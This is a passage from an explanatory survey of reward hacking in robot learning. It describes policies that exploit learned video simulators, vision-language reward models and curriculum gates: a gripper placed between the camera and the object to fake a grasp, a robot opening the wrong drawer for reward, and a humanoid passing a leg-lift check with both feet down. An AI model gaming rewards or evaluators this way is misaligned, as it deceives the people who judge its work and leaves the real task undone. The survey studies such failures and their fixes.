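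The follow-up project did train a policy using only real data, about an hour of a physical ANYmal D walking. Those recordings contained no falls either, so recorded falls are not strictly necessary. But the recordings held 180,000 transitions, more than 20 times as many as Singh's training set, and the penalty discouraged the policy from leaving familiar movements. Li, Krause and Hutter show the policy running on the robot but give no success rate. They say the penalty was not enough for fully stable learning, and that simulated data with contact labels helped.

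### Robot arms that practise in predicted video

For robot arms, the learned simulator is often a network that generates video. The policy usually starts from human or expert demonstrations, so it already behaves sensibly before training in the simulator begins. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also ties the reward to demonstrations. It generates one video from the policy's actions and another from the expert's, then rewards the policy for matching the expert's video. If an object jumps into the gripper in the policy's video, the policy gets little reward unless the expert's video looks similar. Errors common to both videos partly cancel.

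After 400 training steps, average success on the LIBERO tabletop tasks rose from 86.6 to 91.1 percent. When the researchers moved objects or changed the robot's starting position, the gains were 3 to 6.7 points. A reward that compared actions directly, without the video network, added only 1.1 points on the standard tasks. The paper acknowledges that the policy has little opportunity to improve on the expert. The researchers tested it only in LIBERO's simulator, so how well it transfers to hardware is unknown.

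Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, instead rewarded success, which leaves more room for exploitation. They show a video network generating a successful grasp when the actual attempt failed. Their method limits compounding errors by starting some imagined episodes near the difficult moment, such as just before contact. Partway through training, they collect new attempts from the improved policy and update the network with them.

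| Training method | Success after one demonstration per task | Success after all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier video-based method | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

All three reinforcement learning methods used the same 2,500 attempts in LIBERO. Learning from video was more effective because the network could use those attempts to generate many more imagined ones. Jiang and colleagues also report improvements on several physical robots, and a successor, *WoVR+* (2026), reports improvements on six real tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) is closer to the disagreement penalty. It estimates how unreliable each generated video is and gives unreliable ones less influence. Its gains so far are only on LIBERO.

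### Running the exploits on a real robot

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch, without demonstrations, in video networks built from real-robot recordings. In one task, a Unitree G1 had to lift a box by its handle. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the predicted box teleport into its grasp. In another exploit, the hand stayed at a distance and the predicted box moved towards it.

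The researchers deliberately ran these policies on the physical humanoid. The real box did not teleport, and the recordings gave the network examples of what it had predicted wrongly. The researchers repeated the process seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The table shows how many of ten hardware attempts succeeded for the final policies and for two tasks with other robots.

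| Task | Amigo and colleagues' method | PPO in the same video network | Their method with a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid lifts a box | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadruped pushes a cube into a goal | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Arm pushes a T-shaped block into place | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The smaller network was less accurate over whole episodes of the humanoid task and underestimated its own errors more. Accuracy over long runs therefore seemed to matter here, which is compatible with Singh's finding about short runs. PPO's poor results show that a good simulator was not enough on its own. Amigo and colleagues do not report how often the humanoid succeeded before the repairs, so it is unclear how much the repairs helped.

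Singh also retrained copies of the network on new data, but most became worse simulators for training policies, possibly because the retraining did not include the original recordings. Amigo and colleagues retrained their network on the original and new recordings together, so its training still covered what it already predicted well. Singh could not do the same because the 6 million transitions used to train the released network are not public.

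## Robots rewarded by a model that watches the camera

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

The evaluators were people who compared two short video clips at a time and chose the one closer to the goal. A network called a reward predictor learned to score behaviour in line with these choices, and the robot trained on the predicted scores. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that a person had to review only around 0.1 percent of the behaviour. Another simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. But the evaluators could judge only what the camera showed. The researchers fixed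 the grasping task by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to see.

### Why engineers use a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour to supply the reward. It is often now a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can score a video against a written instruction. A hand-written reward usually needs the objects' positions, so engineers working with real robots have to find a substitute. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions checks that look for coloured pixels in one part of the camera image. Such a check works for one task, while a reward model can in principle score behaviour on any task that someone can describe.

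In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tried this on a physical WidowX arm. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations, then practised each task for 6,000 steps, with a reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
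| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B is a vision-language model that Lee and colleagues trained to score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, or by cutting videos short.

The researchers compared 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had 0.906. This measure treats scores that are too high and scores that are too low alike. A model that gave a complete failure a 5 instead of a 1 in one of every six attempts, and scored the rest correctly, would have an error of 0.67. So would a model that scored two-thirds of attempts one point too low and the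 rest correctly. The first model is much riskier as a reward because the robot could earn full marks by failing.

### How a rare false positive takes over

A false positive is a failed attempt that the reward model scores as a success. Suppose a robot sets a cup on a marked spot in 10 percent of attempts. In another 1 percent, it holds the cup in the air where it appears to the camera to be on the spot. The reward model passes all of these hovering cups, 70 percent of the real successes, and no other failures. Only 1.1 percent of failures are false positives, so the model looks reliable.

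Now suppose that each round of training keeps the attempts that passed, and that the new policy repeats them in the same proportions. After n rounds, the ratio of real successes to hovering cups is 10 × 0.7ⁿ. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Rounds of training | Real successes | Hovering cups | Attempts the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
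| 7 | 45% | 55% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 99.8% |

The model's pass rate rises throughout, while real success rises once and then collapses. After the first round, every failure is a hovering cup, which the model passes, so the false-positive rate rises from 1.1 to 100 percent even though the model hasn't changed.

The takeover happens because the robot can repeat the failures that pass. If 1.1 percent of failures passed at random, regardless of what the robot did, failures would make up 12.5 percent of attempts after one round but only 0.2 percent after two, because a failure that passed once would rarely pass again. A false-positive rate measured before training is therefore of little use unless we also know whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

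### Lining up with the camera

A student project at Stanford found an exploit similar to the 2017 one with a modern vision-language model, Gemma-3. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and the model scored pictures of the scene. The students first checked the scores without training anything. When the gripper and target were at the same depth in the picture, the score tracked their closeness reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was behind the other, the correlation was −0.2.

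The simulated robot learned to exploit this weakness during training. More than 80 percent of the gripper's final positions fell in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and only 7 percent of attempts reached the target. The students then gave half of the parallel simulations a side view, which shows depth errors that can't be seen from the front, and kept the front view for the other half. The pattern disappeared, and the success rate rose to 41 percent. The students warn that this fix is specific to their environment and probably won't work in many other cases. They also had time for only a few training runs.

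### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues found a more basic error in Assemble-Nut, a task in which a simulated arm must fit a nut onto a peg. Their reward model, Qwen3-VL-8B, often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. During training, the predicted reward rose but the true success rate stayed at zero.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It works as follows.

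1. A person or a scripted controller provides a few successful demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments.
2. The program cuts each demonstration at every time step. This produces many clips, each labelled as finished or unfinished.
3. A second vision-language model sees some of the clips that the reward model misjudged and proposes a new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better on the clips, and repeats the process for 100 steps.

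The score for an instruction is

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also means an instruction that leads the model to reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid settling on such an instruction, the researchers run the search ten times and keep the best result.

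On a can-placing task, the rewritten instruction cut false positives from 26.1 percent to zero, but the share of successful clips that passed also fell, from 100 to 68.8 percent. Some rewritten instructions are odd, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick looks to the model. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions still did better than those trained with the originals, and on a mug-pushing task they came close to policies trained on the true reward.

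The method also worked on a physical Franka arm that learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 practice episodes, its success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction, and similar to that of an arm trained with a hand-defined success test.

The zero false-positive rate was measured on the same clips that the search used, which show only unfinished versions of good attempts. None shows a gripper blocking the camera or another trick a policy might discover later. Gumbsch and colleagues add that the instruction could overfit to the demonstrations if visual conditions change.

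A simpler way to make a reward model stricter is to raise its threshold. *VLAW* (2026) found that the model's yes-or-no answers marked too many failed attempts as successes. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the hovering-cup example, real success eventually collapses, which a careful developer would notice. *CriticHack* describes a case that is harder to notice, in which real successes and a type of false positive become more common together. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its policy was trained against Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames.

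The researchers also trained policies using RoboReward 8B and the simulator's own record of task completion as rewards. They ran some of the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per reward. "Wrong drawer" means the arm opened the upper drawer further and failed the task.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
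|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendering | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have been pleased with Robometer. The usual accuracy test looks good too. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most failures are easy to recognise because the arm achieves very little. The overall figure is a weighted average:

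0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Robometer ranks a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54 percent of the time, and chance alone would give 50 percent. Wrong-drawer attempts make up 17 percent of the failures, so this weakness is hard to see in a score that covers all failures together.

The paper explains the growth with a formula for an idealised kind of training, which raises the reward but penalises moving away from the starting policy:

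new share = old share × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all attempts)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts should both become more common. Opening the wrong drawer can score lower than opening the right one and still become more common, as long as it scores higher than the many attempts in which the arm accomplishes nothing.

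Developers can apply this rule before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average rewards. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, against 5,040 for a training run. Each outcome has to be compared only with the attempts it can replace. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube but chose cubes by position and ignored their colour. In that task, a wrong stack could replace only a right one. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common in one of three layouts. They rose from 20 to 69 percent there and fell to zero in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies, and the researchers had predicted the results of seven in advance. It is only approximate for real training, which can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

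The last row of the table shows the fix. After each simulated attempt, the program resets every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores the new frames instead. In these frames, an arm that opened the upper drawer appears to have done nothing. The team also tried giving zero reward whenever another object moved, but this failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. Re-rendering needs the simulator's record of every object, so a robot that learns entirely on hardware could not use it directly. Re-rendering also would not help when the gripper blocks the camera.

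### When a video model is the learner

Reward models can also train the video networks that serve as learned simulators. The reward model then scores the generated video, so a network could earn reward for a convincing video in which the task is never completed. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with two general-purpose video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved.

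The researchers then looked for bad videos with high scores and found four patterns. Some videos hid faults behind blur, shadows or objects in the way, some showed almost no movement, some simplified the background, and some broke the laws of physics while appearing to follow the instruction. One video with an obstructed view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. The scorers therefore have flaws that training could exploit, but the rewards did not climb, so the examples are weaker evidence that training learned to exploit them.

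Li and colleagues' replacement first describes the video without seeing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It then lists the task's requirements and checks them against individual frames and tracked motion. The basic reward is

reward = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

where T, P and V are scores for the task, the physics and the picture. A beautiful, physically plausible video of a failed task has T = 0 and P = V = 1, so it would earn 0.3. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the task failed or if the video does not show enough to tell.

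That rule accounted for most of the improvement. On 60 clips that deserved no reward, the system without the rule gave a positive reward to 48 or 51, depending on the underlying model. With the rule, those counts fell to 0 and 3. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave all 60 a positive reward, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because a small positive score does no harm if better videos score higher. The test is also limited because the correct answers came from automatic labels and the team had used these clips while developing the system.

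Training with the new reward and a more exploratory way of generating videos raised accuracy on questions about robot videos by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points across three networks. The study does not test whether a robot trained inside these networks would work better.

### Reward models in new scenes

In an unfamiliar kitchen, the reward model may fail as well as the robot, because it may not have been trained on that kitchen either. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang et al., 2025) compared several rewards on a successful pick-and-place attempt in a simulated scene that was new to the learned models. A hand-written rule still worked because it used the objects' positions, not their appearance. A small network that computed the reward from images gave what the paper calls a "meaningless reward".

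The evidence is thin because it comes from the reward curves for one attempt, but it shows that a reward model can fail without any policy exploiting it. A robot that kept learning in that scene would train on noise or, worse, on reward errors it could learn to reproduce.

Tang and colleagues instead use a video network to generate a picture of the finished task, and reward the robot for making the scene look like that picture. In new scenes, a policy trained this way succeeded in 84.1 percent of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 54.5 percent for one trained in a conventional simulator. But the first policy had also trained in more scenes, so the reward may not explain its higher success rate.

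Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training on varied failures helps the reward model itself generalise. When they removed the artificial failures from a smaller model's training data, its error on one familiar kind of robot barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797, but its error across the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. A developer who tested the model only on the familiar robot would have missed this increase.

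### Fewer false positives, more missed successes

Better reward models have so far made fewer obvious mistakes, but they are still unreliable at detecting failures that look like success, and the stricter ones often miss real progress.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, most of them real. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash did best at 0.77. RoboReward 8B, which had led its makers' own benchmark, scored 0.62. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on whether two parts had made contact.

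When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. Longer reasoning did not correct this, but cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 points. The strongest models of late 2026 were not in the panel and may do better.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model designed to resist exploitation. The model describes in words what has changed in the video since the last step, then estimates progress. Its training videos include many clumsy and failed attempts. The researchers used it to train robots from scratch on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical arm, with no other reward and no demonstrations. The robots reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the reward model.

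Policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini as the reward model often earned high predicted progress while their true success rate stayed near zero. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the reward models' errors by main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
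| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

These shares of each model's errors show that the kind of error changed, but not how often each model was wrong. When SOLE-R1 failed to teach a task, its reward was usually too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. The robot might hover near an object or tap a handle without making progress, which wastes practice time but doesn't teach it to fake success.

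The varied failures in the training data seem to have limited reward hacking, which increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on near-expert videos, some played partly in reverse. They warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar conditions, and that physical robots need separate safety limits and monitoring.

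## A simulated humanoid whose training gates and tests also misreported

Engineers who train a robot use measurements besides the reward to decide when to make training harder and whether the finished policy is robust. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, argues that these measurements can mislead engineers just as a reward can. As evidence, Bora describes a simulated humanoid that kept passing a leg-lifting check with both feet on the ground, and a safety test that rated a gentle push as more dangerous than a hard one.

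Bora lists four kinds of proxy. The reward stands in for the intended behaviour. A curriculum gate, the rule that decides when to make the task harder, stands in for competence, and a test statistic stands in for robustness. A reference motion, a movement for the robot to copy, stands in for a skill the robot could perform.

### One robot, trained in four stages

The humanoid is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy controls 11 joints in the legs and waist, while separate controllers move the arms and neck. Bora, who has no institutional affiliation, trained it with PPO on a single laptop, running 2,048 simulated copies at once. The 13,500 training iterations took about 14 hours.

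The policy first learned to stand and walk, then to walk faster, then to cope with fast arm movements, and finally to lift a leg. Each stage started from the previous stage's network. The last stage needed 21 new inputs, and Bora set their initial weights to zero so that the policy's behaviour did not change until training adjusted those weights.

Bora used one random seed and no physical robot, so the scores can't be compared with real-world results, as the navigation agents' scores were in the sim-vs-real correlation. The simulated motors also have different limits from those intended for the real robot. The fall rates and angles depend on these conditions, but the mathematical arguments below do not.

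### Why a robot told to stand still crept forward

Walking robots commonly earn a reward for matching a commanded speed. The usual formula has the same shape as the Go1's speed score:

exp(−(c − v)²/σ²)

Here c is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. When the command is to stand still, c is 0 and the reward is exp(−v²/σ²). At low speeds this is close to 1 − v²/σ², which has zero slope at v = 0, so drifting at a few centimetres per second barely lowers the reward. With σ = 0.5, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still receives 0.85 out of 1.

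At a low enough speed, a benefit proportional to v outweighs a penalty proportional to v². Suppose that shuffling forward makes balancing slightly easier, and that this adds 0.5v to the reward at low speeds (an invented figure). The total reward, exp(−v²/0.25) + 0.5v, then peaks at about 0.06 metres per second, so training favours a slow creep. Bora's policy crept forward whenever it was told to stand.

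The fix was to subtract λ|v| from the reward when the command is zero. This penalty rises with slope λ starting from zero speed, so standing still earns more reward than drifting slowly as long as λ is larger than the slope of the benefit from drifting. Bora set λ to 1.5. The table compares the two penalties, assuming a weight of 1 for the original reward.

| Drift (m/s) | Reward lost for missing the commanded speed | Added cost, 1.5 × speed |
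|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

With the added cost, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second.

Other humanoid teams use the same formula, and *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) has the same σ of 0.5. *REFINE-DP* (2026) reports that low-speed commands can make a humanoid step in place, overshoot or fail to respond, but does not trace the problem to the shape of the reward. It positions the robot more accurately by commanding footsteps instead of speeds. The opposite failure also occurs. In *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a simulated robot trained with a standard example method kept its balance but stood still when told to walk at 0.625 metres per second.

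A speed penalty is not always necessary. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a spot and stand there, with no reward term for speed. It held a steady stance for 6.74 seconds on average. Unlike Bora's robot, which had only a target speed, theirs had a target position, so drifting away lowered its later rewards. They also found that too large a penalty on squared speed ruined the skill, cutting the average to 0.089 seconds at the highest weight. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* instead sets the command to zero 20 percent of the time so that the robot practises standing. It doesn't report measurements of drift, so we don't know whether practice alone prevents it.

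### A waist stuck at its limit

For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist, following a configuration designed for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit for every recorded step.

If a reward has no term for a joint, the joint's small effects on other terms determine where it goes. Suppose each extra radian of twist raises the balance reward by a small amount b. Without a penalty, the reward is highest at the joint's limit, however small b is. A penalty of μq², where q is the twist in radians, moves the best position to b/(2μ), if that is within the limit.

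| | No waist penalty | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| Episodes with a fall | 2.8% | 5.3% |

A developer who looked only at these figures would have kept the policy that twisted the robot's waist. The rewards may not be fully comparable, since the corrected policy presumably had an extra term to satisfy, but that would not explain the twisted policy's lower fall rate. The twist may have helped the simulated robot balance. But it also left the waist unable to turn any further in that direction, and on hardware it would press the joint against its stop.

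Bora's final version gives the waist a target angle, which is zero half the time, and rewards the policy for matching it. As with the torso-height term that kept the Go1 quadruped off the ground, someone had to notice a missing requirement and add it. Such penalties are already common. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* penalises departures from a default pose, and *AgentWorld* (2025) does so separately for the arms, hips and torso.

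A robot arm gives more controlled evidence. When Zhang and colleagues' reward specified only the hand's position and orientation, a seven-jointed arm reached the target but kept moving its other joints, which could still move in one way without disturbing the hand. The joints moved slowly enough to count as stopped in only 9 percent of time steps, compared with 76 percent when the reward specified the whole posture. A very small speed penalty raised the figure to 78 percent. These results are averages over five seeds, but they also come only from simulation.

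### A gate that never refused

In the leg-lifting stage, training raised the height of the reference motion in steps. A gate allowed each increase if the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

The robot never lifted its leg. The hip that should have raised it missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, yet the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If one joint out of n misses by e for a fraction ρ of the movement, it adds

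ρe/n

to the average. With ten joints and a miss lasting about 30 percent of the movement, the hip added just 0.3 × 1.03/10, or 0.03 radians. If the other joints had been perfect, the hip could have missed by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, and still passed. Checking for falls did not help either, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

The gate approved all seven increases, each about as soon as its minimum waiting time allowed. Bora uses information theory to explain why this record is not evidence of competence. The information that the gate's decision, G, gives about whether the robot has the skill, C, cannot exceed the entropy of G, which measures how unpredictable the decision is. A decision that is always "pass" has zero entropy, so it gives no information about C. The gate was not necessarily faulty, since a working gate would also pass a robot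 that was competent throughout. But an engineer needs to see it refuse an incompetent robot before relying on it.

Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, and measuring the outcome directly. For a leg lift, the raised foot should carry less than 1 newton for long enough and reach a minimum height. These thresholds can also be wrong. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50 percent of the swing, but the reference motion at half height kept it in the air for only about 30 percent. Playing the reference on the simulated robot before training would reveal such a mistake.

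Restarting a stage also lowered the training difficulty, because the saved files contained the network but not the curriculum level. A policy that had been practising at up to 1.7 metres per second went back to a maximum of 1.0, and the limit did not rise again for 2,000 iterations. The terrain became easier too. Scores from before and after a restart are not comparable, since the later policy may have had easier tasks.

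Published tests of humanoids that copy human movement also differ in whether they average the error across the body. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) counts an attempt as failed if either the average joint error or the error in the robot's root height exceeds 0.2 metres. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) counts it as failed if any selected body part is more than 0.5 metres out of place. If one of 14 body parts is 0.6 metres off and the rest are perfect, the average error is about 0.04 metres, so the attempt passes an average-error test but fails one that checks each part. *GenTrack* (2026) compares several systems under a common rule and uses the average-error test only as a diagnostic.

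Some walking curricula already measure an outcome. In *LoComposition* (2026), a quadruped moves to harder terrain if it crosses more than half of its patch, and to easier terrain if it covers less than half the commanded distance. The paper still warns that the level reached is an internal measure of progress, because the same level means different obstacle sizes on different terrain. According to *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), curricula for legged robots rely heavily on prior knowledge of how hard the tasks are and how well the robot should do. Bora's air-time threshold was wrong because of an error in this kind of prior knowledge.

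### Pushing every robot at the same moment

Bora tested balance by restarting many simulated robots together, waiting a fixed time and then pushing them all. A walking robot is easier to knock over at some points in its stride than at others, and starting the robots together meant that the push caught them all at nearly the same point. If a stride lasts P seconds and the push comes after t₀ seconds, that point is the remainder when t₀ is divided by P. The test therefore measured the fall rate at one point in the stride instead of the average over the whole stride. Adding more robots made the measurement more precise but did not correct this error.

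A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 percent of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50 percent. The robots also seemed much weaker on one side than the other. Synchronisation alone does not explain why the harder push knocked over fewer robots, since both pushes should have arrived at the same point in the stride. The harder push may have triggered a recovery step that the gentler one did not, but Bora did not investigate this.

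Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one stride. The difference between the sides disappeared, and harder pushes caused more falls. The corrected fall rates combine four push directions.

| Robots that fell | 0.5 m/s push | 1.0 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2.0 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |

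Training had included pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second, so the last three columns show performance beyond the trained range. The random push times were still spread slightly unevenly across the stride. If a stride lasted 0.8 seconds, a one-second window would cover a quarter of it twice, so pushes would be twice as likely in that part. A window of exactly one or two strides would avoid this.

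Two other measurements were wrong for different reasons. The test program reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although the intended claim was about every direction. Its result therefore showed no falls even though pushes from another direction knocked over 38 percent of the robots. During leg-lift training, the log showed the foot reaching 61 to 69 percent of its target height, but the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. The random variation in the policy's actions during training was large enough at the ankle to tip the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass, and the lift disappeared when this variation was switched off.

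Synchronised restarts can distort training as well as testing. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) examines simulated training in which the policy is updated after short stretches of each attempt. In a cube-stacking task with 100 steps per attempt and an update every 25, robots that restarted together supplied each update with data from only one quarter of the task. Starting them at different points made learning faster and more stable across ten seeds. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses the same staggering to estimate the safety cost of a whole attempt from short pieces. Lim and Yoo warn that some bias remains because earlier versions of the policy influenced where each piece began.

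However, staggering the robots' timing made no clear difference to humanoid walking. Bharthulwar and colleagues suggest that this was because the robots fell at unpredictable times, which put them out of step anyway. Falls would not have done this in Bora's push test if the robots were walking steadily before the push. Neither of the other studies measured pushes at different points in a stride, so they support the general concern about synchronisation but not Bora's fall rates.

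### A motion the robot could not perform

The leg lift also failed because the reference motion included a pose the robot could not hold. Bora had written the motion by hand, and every joint angle was within its limits. But in the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its standing foot. A robot that copied the pose slowly would fall over, and the heavy penalty for falling encouraged the policy to keep both feet down. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none produced a real lift.

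Leaning the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres per degree, so correcting the whole offset required about 22 degrees. Bora used 20, which left an offset of 2 centimetres. The corrected reference then became part of the motor command:

joint target = default angle + 0.5 × policy's action + reference offset

If the policy outputs zero, the robot performs the reference motion, so the policy only has to learn corrections. Without corrections, the reference kept the foot off the ground for the whole movement. A policy that had to discover the lean from the reward alone leaned only 1 to 3 degrees. The balance check suits slow movements like this one, but a running or jumping robot can let its centre of mass pass outside its foot without falling.

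Several teams have found related problems in movements adapted from human recordings. *OmniTrack* (2026) reports that policies optimize the tracking reward even when the reference motion floats above the floor or passes through it, and often fail as a result. It corrects the reference motions before training. In *RoboForge* (2026), deliberately corrupting the human recordings reduced tracking success from 89.5 to 62.5 percent. Training on corrected references was also faster and ended with a higher reward.

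Sources agree less on whether a better reward can compensate for flawed reference motions. Bora says that no reward can make an impossible motion possible. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) found that humanoid policies could track most of 21 motions despite flaws in the references. However, the flaws made the policies less robust and a few motions difficult or impossible to learn. They suggest that enough work on the reward and on randomising the physics could mostly overcome such flaws, but they deliberately left that work out of their experiments. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) gives tracking less weight when the reference looks unstable, so the policy is free to keep its balance.

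These positions are compatible if the aim is a movement close to the reference. A robot can dance well without copying errors in the reference, such as a foot that briefly sinks into the floor. But a reward that favours balance over tracking may produce a stable robot that lacks the skill, for example one that keeps both feet on the ground when it should lift a leg.

### One arm held out to the side

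Bora's clearest failure in new conditions came from a policy trained with the robot's arms fixed in place. When one arm was held out sideways, the extra load acted on the hip, and the robot tipped over within about two seconds. The policy had never needed to adjust to the position of the arms, so the failure came from a lack of skill and had little to do with the reward.

Bora's remedy was to move the arms during training and give the policy their positions and speeds. The policy does not receive the commands that move the arms, so it should respond the same way whether a script or a human operator controls them. After a later training stage with faster arm movements, the robot drifted 14 centimetres during the fastest sequence, down from 37. *AgentWorld* likewise randomises arm positions while its humanoids learn to walk, and *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable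 Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* runs the upper-body policy while training the legs.

### Which failures were reward hacking?

Bora groups most of these failures under "proxy divergence", in which a measurement indicates success without the intended result. The category is useful to an engineer looking for errors, but it is broader than reward hacking. The forward creep and the twisted waist do count as reward hacking, because training reinforced behaviour that scored well without serving the designer's purpose.

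The curriculum gate is a more debatable case because it passed every policy it checked, so it exerted no selection pressure. The reward and the fall penalty are enough to explain why the robot kept both feet on the ground, and the gate only failed to detect it. Bora argues that training optimises against a gate as it does against a reward, since the gate selects the policies that pass. That could happen with a gate that rejected some policies, for instance if a team trained many and continued only with those that passed.

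The push test's result was a measurement error, and Bora agrees that the error arose without optimisation. The robots would have walked the same way if nobody had run the test. But if developers used it to choose between policies, they would favour whichever one happened to be stable at the moment of the push.

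## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

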